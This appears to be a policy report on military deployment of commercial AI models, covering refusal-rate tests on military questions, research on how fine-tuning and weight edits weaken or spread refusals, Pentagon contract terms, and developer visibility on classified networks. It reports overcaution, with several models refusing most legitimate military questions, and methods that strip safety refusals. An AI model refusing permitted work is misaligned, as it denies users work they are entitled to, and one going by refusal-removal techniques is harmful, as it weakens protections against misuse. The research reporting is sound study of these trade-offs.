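| Setting (invented figures) | Legitimate requests refused, of 980 | Forbidden requests refused, of 20 | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98 | 18 | 11.6% |
| Loose | 10 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Selective | 2 | 18 | 2.0% |

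Moving from the strict to the loose setting cuts the share of legitimate requests the model refuses from 10% to about 1%, but it also raises the number of forbidden requests the model answers from two to ten. The change still looks like a great improvement for users, because forbidden requests are so rare that the eight extra answers hardly affect the overall rate.

The selective setting has the same overall refusal rate as the loose one but keeps all of the protection. Either would satisfy a contract that required a refusal rate of 2%. To distinguish them, a tester has to count refusals of legitimate and forbidden requests separately. Ahmed and Iyer likewise advise Google's customers to use one test set of harmful requests and another of benign ones.

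The developer and the Pentagon must also agree on which requests are forbidden. If the developer forbids a use that the contract allows, a model that refuses it will pass the developer's test but fail the Pentagon's.

### Refusals of legitimate military questions

Published military tests mainly cover legitimate requests. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted every question in their set to be one a soldier might properly ask. Veterans wrote the questions without AI help, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The researchers then had three AI models write variations of them and kept the best 1,500.

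The researchers sorted replies in two steps. A program first searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another AI model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the information. An evasive reply without any of these phrases would have been counted as an answer, so the true rates of evasion may be somewhat higher. Three different AI judges agreed on at least 98.6% of the replies they had in common, but the researchers had not yet checked the judges against human labels.

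The table gives results for some of the public models and one of EdgeRunner's. The first four columns of figures cover the veterans' questions.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank | Refused, 1,500 variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 25.7% |
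| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

OpenAI's models refused far more often than most of their American rivals. This may help explain why the Pentagon asked OpenAI in particular for fewer refusals, since the tests date from about the same time as the disputed contract. The higher refusal rate also means OpenAI would have to change its public model the most to satisfy such a request.

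Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it used reasoning, working through a problem before answering, as when it did not. The Grok product on GenAI.mil offers a choice of reasoning modes, so how often it refuses may depend on the mode.

Every model in the table refused fewer of the machine-written variations than of the veterans' original questions, some by a wide margin, so rewording the questions can change the refusal rate considerably. EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily judge how typical they are. Because of that secrecy and the company's commercial interest, its ranking of models is probably more informative than its absolute figures. Neither this test nor *ARMOR 2025* included a government edition.

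### Whether a change stays within one subject

A developer that relaxes refusals for military questions presumably wants to leave its model's other refusals unchanged. This is difficult because refusals tend to spread between similar requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, as it was trained to refuse toxic requests. Early in the training, the model also began to refuse harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that each training example also affects how the model responds to similar requests. Training a model to refuse less could spread in the same way. For example, a model trained to answer questions about protecting a base from a chemical attack could also become more willing to answer questions about carrying one out, because the two have much in common.

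EdgeRunner's results include a direct example of such spreading. FitzGerald and colleagues tested many versions of the company's 20-billion-parameter military model, with weights altered to reduce refusals. The original model answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions. One altered version answered 69.5%, but its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. It also refused only 57% of a separate set of non-military prompts, compared with 95% for the most lightly altered version. Another version answered 93% of the veterans' questions and refused 10% of the non-military prompts. Its scores fell by 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones.

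The researchers used a method aimed at refusals in general, so these figures do not prove that military refusals are inseparable from others. They recommend military models that drop only the refusals that hinder a mission. They believe this requires specialized training from a much earlier stage. The recommendation may be sound, but it favors companies such as EdgeRunner over developers that adapt a finished commercial model.

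Refusals can weaken even when nobody is trying to change them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained seven chat models further on harmless data. Training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals of harmful requests in all 21 runs that used LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points. Dolly, a similar collection, weakened refusals in 18 runs, also with a typical rise of 22 points, and a set of programming instructions weakened them in 15 runs, with a typical rise of 15 points. Training the full models weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and those models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

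The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of training data. Data for narrow tasks mostly changed refusals by only a few points, with the exception of a set of school mathematics problems that weakened one model's refusals by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training on the same model with a different random starting point also changed harmful compliance, typically by 5 points and by as much as 26.

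Training a model to refuse better in some areas can make it less safe in others. *PsychoSafe* trained Qwen 3.5 27B on five sensitive subjects. On a standard safety test, the trained model complied with almost no harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than before. But on hostile prompts outside the five subjects, it was much less safe than the original model. The paper recommends the trained model only for specialized services with known risks, such as mental health platforms.

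*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It examined features of harmful training requests that a model learns to associate with refusing, even when they appear in harmless requests. Adding harmless training examples that closely matched those features balanced safety and usefulness better than adding everyday instructions from Alpaca, which led to many needless refusals. In some tests, though, resistance to attacks was slightly weaker than with other methods. The equivalent for a military edition would be to train on pairs of similar requests, one permitted and one forbidden, so that the model learns the difference.

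*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested another approach, removing the explicit statement of refusal that example answers in safety training usually contain. The resulting models made fewer false refusals, with no consistent loss of safety on four tests that use deceptive prompts and no consistent loss of ability on six general tests. The safety result may not hold for attacks that these tests don't cover.

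None of these experiments involved Claude Gov or any other government edition, and most used open-weight models much weaker than today's leading systems. But if Anthropic used further training to improve Claude Gov's language and cybersecurity skills, that training could also have shifted refusals on unrelated subjects, even if the company wanted to change only the handling of classified material. Because repeated training runs on identical data can differ so much, a developer would have to test each trained version separately, using both forbidden requests on non-military subjects and legitimate requests on military ones.

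## What the usage terms allow and forbid

A developer's standard usage policy applies to the public, but a large government customer can negotiate its own terms. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has insisted on a clause allowing it to use models for any lawful purpose. xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed to this for classified work. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep two prohibitions in its contract.

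Outsiders can only partly compare these terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreement, and reporters have quoted passages from Google's. Anthropic has published its general policy and described its two prohibitions, but it has not published its Pentagon contracts. Little is known about xAI's classified agreement except that the company accepted the clause.

### Anthropic's terms

AI companies used to forbid much more. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, as The Intercept noted.

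Anthropic has loosened its rules for selected customers. Its *Usage Policy* lets it tailor restrictions by contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may permit. Before agreeing, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. Anthropic also wants the agency to stay in regular contact. The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations remain in force.

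The Pentagon's contracts were probably looser than this. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the military was using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. A strict ban on "the design or use of weapons" would be hard to reconcile with much operational planning. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, named only two uses that Anthropic would not permit:

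- mass domestic surveillance; and
- fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

Both prohibitions are narrow. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, and lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. A ban on mass surveillance would presumably allow an investigation of one suspect under a warrant, whereas Anthropic's published exceptions rule out all domestic surveillance. Amodei did not say how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass".

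The 2025 Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. But an autonomous system is not necessarily a weapon, so the phrase does not prove that any company broke its own limits.

### The January 2026 instruction

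Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the Pentagon's position on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth stressed speed throughout the memorandum, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a model does not behave as its makers and users intend.

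The instruction reversed the usual practice, in which an agency buying commercial software under the ordinary federal rules starts from the seller's standard terms, including any acceptable use policy. The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that suppliers restrict the government's use of their products all the time. An agency can ask for broader rights, but the seller has to agree and may charge more. An agency that orders through the GSA gets whatever terms the GSA negotiated and usually can't override them.

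The Pentagon's 2025 awards to the four AI companies were instead other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of these rules. The company and the Pentagon negotiate the terms of each agreement, including whether it contains restrictions.

An "any lawful use" clause removes the additional limits a supplier would otherwise impose, but it does not make any illegal use legal. Defense One (2026) described the effect as holding AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force.

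Hegseth's instruction may also extend beyond contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the words "usage policy constraints" as covering technical safeguards, including a model's refusals. This is reasonable because developers train their models partly to follow their usage policies, and a model that declines a lawful military request for that reason limits the military just as a written ban does. The GSA has since drafted a similar rule for civilian agencies, under which a supplier's AI system could not refuse to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

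### The failed negotiation with Anthropic

The instruction put the Pentagon in conflict with Anthropic, the only company whose model was already in use on its classified networks. In negotiations over a further agreement for those networks, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept use for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions. By February 20, the Pentagon was threatening to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

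Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the meeting, that the tone was cordial but Amodei did not change his position on either point. A senior Pentagon official told the newspaper that military operations need tools without built-in limitations. The official added that the Pentagon had only issued lawful orders, and that using Claude legally would be the military's responsibility.

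Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He offered to keep serving the military with the two exceptions in place, or to help it change suppliers without disruption. The Pentagon announced the supply-chain risk designation the next day.

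Neither side claimed that the two exceptions had stopped an operation. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell argued that open-ended permission would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", but according to Fortune (2026), neither he nor other officials had explained in detail how they wanted to use the model. The Pentagon denied that it intended to spy on Americans. The dispute was therefore mostly about who had the authority to rule out a use, and less about any use the military had planned.

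### xAI's acceptance

xAI agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems before the talks with Anthropic failed, according to Axios. No restrictions on particular uses are known. The xAI and Google papers that The Intercept obtained have no counterpart to the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment, which the government blacked out. But those papers do not include either company's classified agreement, so the comparison shows little about what xAI finally signed.

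Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms, according to Nolan.

### OpenAI's February agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's designation. It listed three red lines: its technology may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens. OpenAI also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier contract for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

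The published contract language is weaker than the red lines. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as each use also fits the military's operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The military decides what its operational needs are, and the excerpt does not identify whose protocols apply.

The Pentagon agreed that OpenAI's system would not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but the word "independently" still allows it a large role. A model could sort through surveillance footage, rank the targets it finds and recommend a weapon for each, and it would arguably not be acting independently as long as a person approved the result. The contract excerpt does not specify how carefully that person must review the result. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that an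 operator with less than a few seconds to think may become a rubber stamp.

The ban also applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid using the model to direct it. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires less human control than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quoted an Army colonel who believed that the original 2012 version required a human in every decision to fire, and called him "simply wrong". Michael Horowitz, the official who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

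The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure. It bars OpenAI's system from taking over decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities". It does not cover decisions for which no law or policy requires that approval, however serious the consequences.

OpenAI responded to this kind of criticism that it delivers the model only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on board. Cloud-only delivery is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection, but less of an obstacle for a weapon that stays connected to a network, because it could receive instructions from a model elsewhere.

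### The March surveillance amendment

OpenAI's original terms on surveillance drew the most criticism. They prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and both adjectives left gaps. Monitoring with even a minor constraint is not "unconstrained", and information that a data broker sells openly may not be "private", even if it records a phone's location every hour for a year. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the wording would have left purchased location data, web browsing records and personal financial information available for use.

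This gap mattered because current US law generally allows such purchases. As Amodei noted in his refusal, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Analysts could always use such records to examine a few people, but an AI model could assemble them for millions.

After protests by users and employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published the new language on March 2, though Axios reported at the time that the two sides had not formally signed it. It has two parts:

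- Consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to carry out domestic surveillance of US nationals or other US persons.
- The Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including with personal information bought commercially.

The amendment is a clear improvement. It explicitly covers purchased data and applies to domestic surveillance in general, not only to "mass" or "unconstrained" surveillance. Because it records the Pentagon's understanding, government lawyers would find it harder to argue later that data bought from brokers falls outside the ban.

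The word "intentionally" still leaves a large loophole. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts using location data from millions of phones, and the answer includes detailed profiles of several hundred Americans who happened to be nearby. The analyst intended to study the arms dealer, so the Pentagon could argue that it had not intentionally surveilled anyone in the United States, even though the profiles exist and someone may use them. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or sets rules for handling them, and the published excerpt does neither.

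The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", are also ambiguous. They could reinforce the ban, or they could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman considers the second reading more likely because the rest of the published agreement also defines its limits by existing law. But that reading would make the specific mention of purchased data hard to explain, since buying it is generally legal. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

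### Google's April amendment

Google's amended contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The amendment mentions the same two uses as the other companies' red lines, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It states that the system "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" these purposes, in a sentence that ends "without appropriate human oversight and control".

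This language commits the Pentagon to very little. "Not intended for" describes Google's intent, and a customer can use a product in unintended ways without breaking a contract. "Should not" is usually advice. Lawyers who want to create an obligation normally write "shall not" or "must not", as OpenAI and the Pentagon did in March. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

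The end of the sentence weakens it further. If "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to both uses, even the advice does not discourage mass surveillance of Americans when there is appropriate oversight and control. The passages reporters have quoted do not define "appropriate".

Google also agreed that the contract gives it no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract at least seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's lacked even this guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

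Google still has some control over what it builds. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A company that refuses a weapons project may still have no say over how the military uses a general-purpose model it has already supplied.

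The table compares the terms for classified work, as far as they are known. Anthropic's row shows the terms on which it insisted.

| Company | Accepts any lawful use | Uses named in the terms | Who controls the safeguards | Veto over lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Bans mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Contract not public | For the two banned uses only |
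| xAI | Yes | None known | Contract not public | None known |
| OpenAI | Yes | Bans intentional domestic surveillance of US persons; bans independent direction of autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions where law or policy requires a human | OpenAI, which claims "full discretion" | None in the published text, though its safeguards could block a use |
| Google | Yes | Advises against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must help adjust them at the government's request | None, by the contract's own terms |

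OpenAI allows the Pentagon to use its model for all lawful purposes but claims full discretion over classifiers that might block some of them. In Washington Technology, Tillipman notes that if a classifier stopped a lawful use, which provision would prevail depends on contract language that OpenAI has not published. If OpenAI's claim is correct, it has more practical power over the military's use of its model than its contract terms suggest, provided that it can see what users are doing on a classified network. The Pentagon would then have accepted from OpenAI something close to what it refused from Anthropic.

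Altman has described this power as depending on the Pentagon's patience. Tillipman reported that he told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

### Bans that depend on existing law

Anthropic and OpenAI name similar red lines, but Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the government can change or reinterpret.

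Suppose Pentagon policy today requires an officer to approve each strike by a certain type of drone. OpenAI's model may not direct that drone independently, because department policy requires human control. Next year the Pentagon drops the requirement. If the contract follows whatever policy is in force at the time, the ban on this use disappears even though the contract's wording hasn't changed, but if it follows the policy in force at signing, the ban remains.

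OpenAI says that later changes to surveillance and weapons rules would not loosen the limits on its models, because its contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". If the full text supports this, the Pentagon would have to honor the old limits even after Congress or the department had relaxed them for everyone else.

The published excerpts give this claim only limited support. They cite the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which suggests a fixed version, but only in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment. The ban on independently directing weapons refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. The years in the names of the surveillance laws do not fix a version either. For example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes, keeps that name however often Congress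 amends it. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology that a phrase such as "as in effect on" a given date would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published such language.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people involved in the debate can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A contract that bans such weapons without defining them may therefore depend on whatever definition the Pentagon adopts.

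The same presidential memorandum bars the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but, again, not for lawful surveillance. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that insists on stricter limits than the law requires may now risk more than a single contract.

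The government can also reinterpret a law without changing it. Tillipman stresses that the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so during an operation. On a classified network, few outsiders would learn that a legal question had arisen. A company could dispute the government's interpretation, but a decision might take months or years. Under ordinary federal contracts, the supplier usually has to keep working in the meantime, and the typical remedy is money. Under an other transaction agreement, the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

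Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI generally could not sue the government for violating other people's Fourth Amendment rights, which protect against unreasonable searches. But if the contract requires the Pentagon to respect those rights, OpenAI can treat a violation as a breach and, by its own account, end the contract. Tillipman points out that OpenAI can do so only after the prohibited use has occurred.

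### The argument over who should set limits

The Pentagon argues that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for the use of force. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael as arguing that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". After Amodei's refusal, Michael made the point more crudely in a social media post, accusing Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the military personally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

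The principle does not depend on trusting the current administration. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares Anthropic's demand to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and telling the military which missions to fly. He distrusts the administration and calls its threats against Anthropic disproportionate, but asks readers to imagine a different president in 2029 and a company that refuses to let its model support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who sided with Anthropic would probably want that president to be able to overrule or replace the company.

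Amodei accepted part of this argument. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two exceptions on separate grounds.

He wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, agreed. He had been at the center of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that Google left in 2018 after employee protests. Fortune reported that he called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" and wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". He added that he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he had had for Google in 2018.

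The F-35 comparison is weaker here. If an aircraft maker warned the Air Force not to exceed a certain speed, it would be describing the limits of its product, and few people would accuse it of dictating policy. But manufacturers usually give such limits as technical guidance, while Anthropic wanted a binding ban. The Pentagon could reply that it tests its own weapons and can judge when one is ready. Hegseth's January memorandum weakens that reply, because it listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid deployment.

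Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democracy, and that some of it is legal only because lawmakers have not caught up with AI. His best example is the purchase of location and browsing records, since Congress wrote the main surveillance laws before machines could combine such records for a whole population. Rozenshtein agrees that "lawful" covers more than it used to. But he also thinks that AI analysis of publicly available information might be what an intelligence agency needs to find a real threat, and that Congress should decide how much is acceptable. If the surveillance laws are outdated, that is a reason to change them, but it does not by itself show that a company should write the new ones.

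A company may still decline to sell. Rozenshtein considers this the simple part of the dispute because Anthropic can keep its red lines and the Pentagon can find another supplier. Amodei likewise called the choice of contractors the Pentagon's prerogative. Anthropic's refusal did little to constrain the government directly, because OpenAI signed a day later. It may have had an indirect effect, since public support for Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI to extend its own surveillance ban to purchased data.

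Just Security published an argument that Anthropic's competitors should not step in on "lawful use" terms. All four companies had publicly committed to red lines, and a company that undercut Anthropic would damage the credibility of all of those commitments, including its own.

More than 600 Google employees made a similar case to their own management. They signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the classified agreement, arguing that this was the only way to prevent misuse, according to Tom's Hardware. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance or weapons, and that staff could not see or verify how the military would use their work. The researcher conceded that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The greater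 concern was that "all lawful purposes" contracts signed now would set a precedent and may be hard to tighten when the models become more capable.

Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A spokesperson told Axios that the company still opposed using AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans "without appropriate human oversight". The spokesperson's statement repeats the contract's wording and does not answer the objection that the wording is unenforceable. Google can argue that its main competitors accepted the same clause and that refusing it carries serious legal and business risks, as Anthropic's experience showed.

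Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to companies deciding these matters at all. She told The Intercept that private corporations are gaining power over "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She included both the targeting recommendations a company's model produces and the guardrails a company places on a state's military. Her criticism therefore applies to Anthropic's red lines as well as to the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. She also considers it a conflict of interest that the 2025 contracts ask AI companies to forecast the risks of their own products, and has called for independent assessment.

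Developers can't avoid such decisions entirely, because they choose what a model learns to refuse whenever they train it. A government that wanted to make these choices itself would need people who understand the models well enough. Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon gave up much of this expertise over decades of outsourcing and now mostly rents AI that it has little ability to control or oversee. They want the government to accept the upfront costs of rebuilding its own capacity, beginning with the data that military AI relies on, though it could still buy commercial technology. In their view, removing a supplier's restrictions does not give the public control over military AI if the government still depends on suppliers to build and run it.

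Rozenshtein and Tillipman conclude that the rules should come from public law. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it in private. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days, largely in response to criticism on social media. Legislation would apply to every supplier and outlast any one defense secretary or chief executive. Congress was still far from passing such rules when Google signed its agreement.

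## How models are run on classified networks and what the developer can see

A developer can enforce its usage terms only if it finds out about breaches. It can search its own logs on the public service, but other organizations usually run the machines on a classified network, and the developer's employees can't access that network without clearances and permission. What the developer can learn there depends on who hosts the model, who keeps the records and what those organizations choose to share.

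### The route to a classified user

Anthropic's arrangement is the best documented, because the company had to explain it in court after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, always through partner companies' platforms. When Anthropic finishes training a new model, it hands over a copy of the weights. Neither side disputes that Anthropic's part in deployment ends with supplying the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the destination meets the official definition of air-gapped, someone has to carry the weights across by hand, for example on an encrypted drive.

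Cloud companies and the Pentagon then check the model's security and evaluate its behavior. The testers write prompts that mimic real tasks and compare the answers with baseline results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so it knows only what the testers tell it about the results. It responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

An official also has to accept the remaining security risk before anyone uses the model for operations. This process can be slow even for unclassified work. ChatGPT Mil opened about eight weeks after OpenAI's target date, following what Defense One described as months of security testing.

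After approval, a cloud company runs the model on servers inside the classified environment. AWS hosts Claude Gov. The Pentagon may hold the encryption keys to stored data, but in practice prompts and answers have to be unencrypted on the server while the model processes them. Whoever administers the server could, in principle, record them.

Most users work in an integrator's software, such as Palantir's, and never deal with the host. The software sends requests to Claude in the background. Palantir has offered Claude this way in its own IL6 environment. The integrator writes the system instructions, chooses which documents accompany a request and configures what the software records. The integrator's records are probably the fullest in the chain, because its software handles the user's identity and the source documents as well as the request and the answer.

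A deployed Claude model does not change with use, and nobody can patch it like ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces it, and testing starts again. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public sector business, declared under oath that the Pentagon has to approve and install any such change, according to AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*. S&P Global reported that the government conceded at a hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model without the government's consent, but said an audit was under way.

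The Pentagon will still want new versions, because a model that never changes soon becomes outdated. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the appeals court relied on this point when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September 2026. The court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. But replacing a model gives Anthropic no information about how people used it.

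The table shows who holds what at each step. The entries for hosting and integration are partly inferences from how such systems normally work.

| Step | Weights | Logs | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Government testing | Anthropic, with a copy for the testers | Cloud company and Pentagon | The Pentagon, by withholding approval |
| Hosting | A copy on the cloud company's classified servers | Operating logs with the cloud company; prompts and answers belong to the Pentagon | The cloud company, by shutting down the servers; the Pentagon, by ordering it to |
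| Integration | The integrator needs no copy of its own | Records of users, documents and answers in the integrator's software | The integrator, by disconnecting the model; the Pentagon, by ordering it to or closing accounts |
| Replacement | A new copy takes the place of the old one | Old records stay inside the network | The Pentagon, which approves and installs the new version |

### OpenAI's cloud, Google's servers and devices in the field

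OpenAI promises to stay more closely involved in classified work, by delivering its models only through the cloud and running the safeguards itself.

A model in a cloud runs on a provider's servers instead of the user's own device, but a cloud for classified data is closed to the internet. Claude Gov and OpenAI's model both run in clouds, and the two arrangements differ mainly in who operates the safeguards. Anthropic left them to the host, the integrator and the military, while OpenAI says it operates them itself. OpenAI's cleared staff would presumably have to do this work from inside the network, and each updated classifier would have to pass the same controls as any other software.

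OpenAI did not name the host in its announcement or say who holds the weights and logs. A company that runs the classifiers can at least block individual requests. The host and the Pentagon can presumably still shut down the servers.

Google's arrangement may combine features of both. A spokesperson said the company provides access to its commercial models "including on Google infrastructure", ClearanceJobs reported. This wording suggests that some of the models may run on machines Google doesn't own. Where Google hosts the models, it should at least have operating logs.

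Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Google "has no visibility into how the AI is deployed" on the classified network. Krell is an outside consultant, so his remark is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the Google DeepMind researcher who said that staff could not see or verify how the military would use their work.

A developer has the least contact with a model that runs on a device in the field, such as a laptop at a forward base or a computer aboard a drone. The device holds the weights and whatever logs its software keeps. Whoever controls the device can switch the model off, and an enemy who captures it may be able to copy the weights. The model can work without a connection, so a classifier on a remote server can't check its requests. The developer learns how the model was used only if someone later retrieves the logs and shares them.

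OpenAI says it is not deploying its models on such devices for the Pentagon. This assurance can't cover models whose weights it has already published. OpenAI has no accounts or logs that show how others, such as EdgeRunner AI, use their copies of gpt-oss-20b.

### One request in three settings

Suppose an analyst wants a summary of 200 intercepted text messages between suspected arms smugglers, with a list of everyone mentioned. Real intercepts are usually classified, so in the examples for the public service and the IL5 cloud, the messages come from an unclassified training exercise.

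On the public service, the request travels over the internet to the developer's systems along with the analyst's account details. A classifier screens the request, the model writes the summary, and the developer stores both in its logs. The developer can later check how often this account sends similar requests. It can't easily tell whether the user is an analyst, a novelist or a smuggler, and it can't see what happens to the summary after the user copies it into a report.

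In an IL5 cloud such as the one behind GenAI.mil, the analyst logs in through the Pentagon's portal, and the request travels over NIPRNet to a restricted part of a commercial cloud. The same classifiers may run there, but the text belongs to the Pentagon, so the developer can review it only as far as the contract allows. The company running the service still needs operating records for billing and security, and these show how heavily the customer uses the service. The records may identify the analyst by name, or the portal may pass on only an anonymous code.

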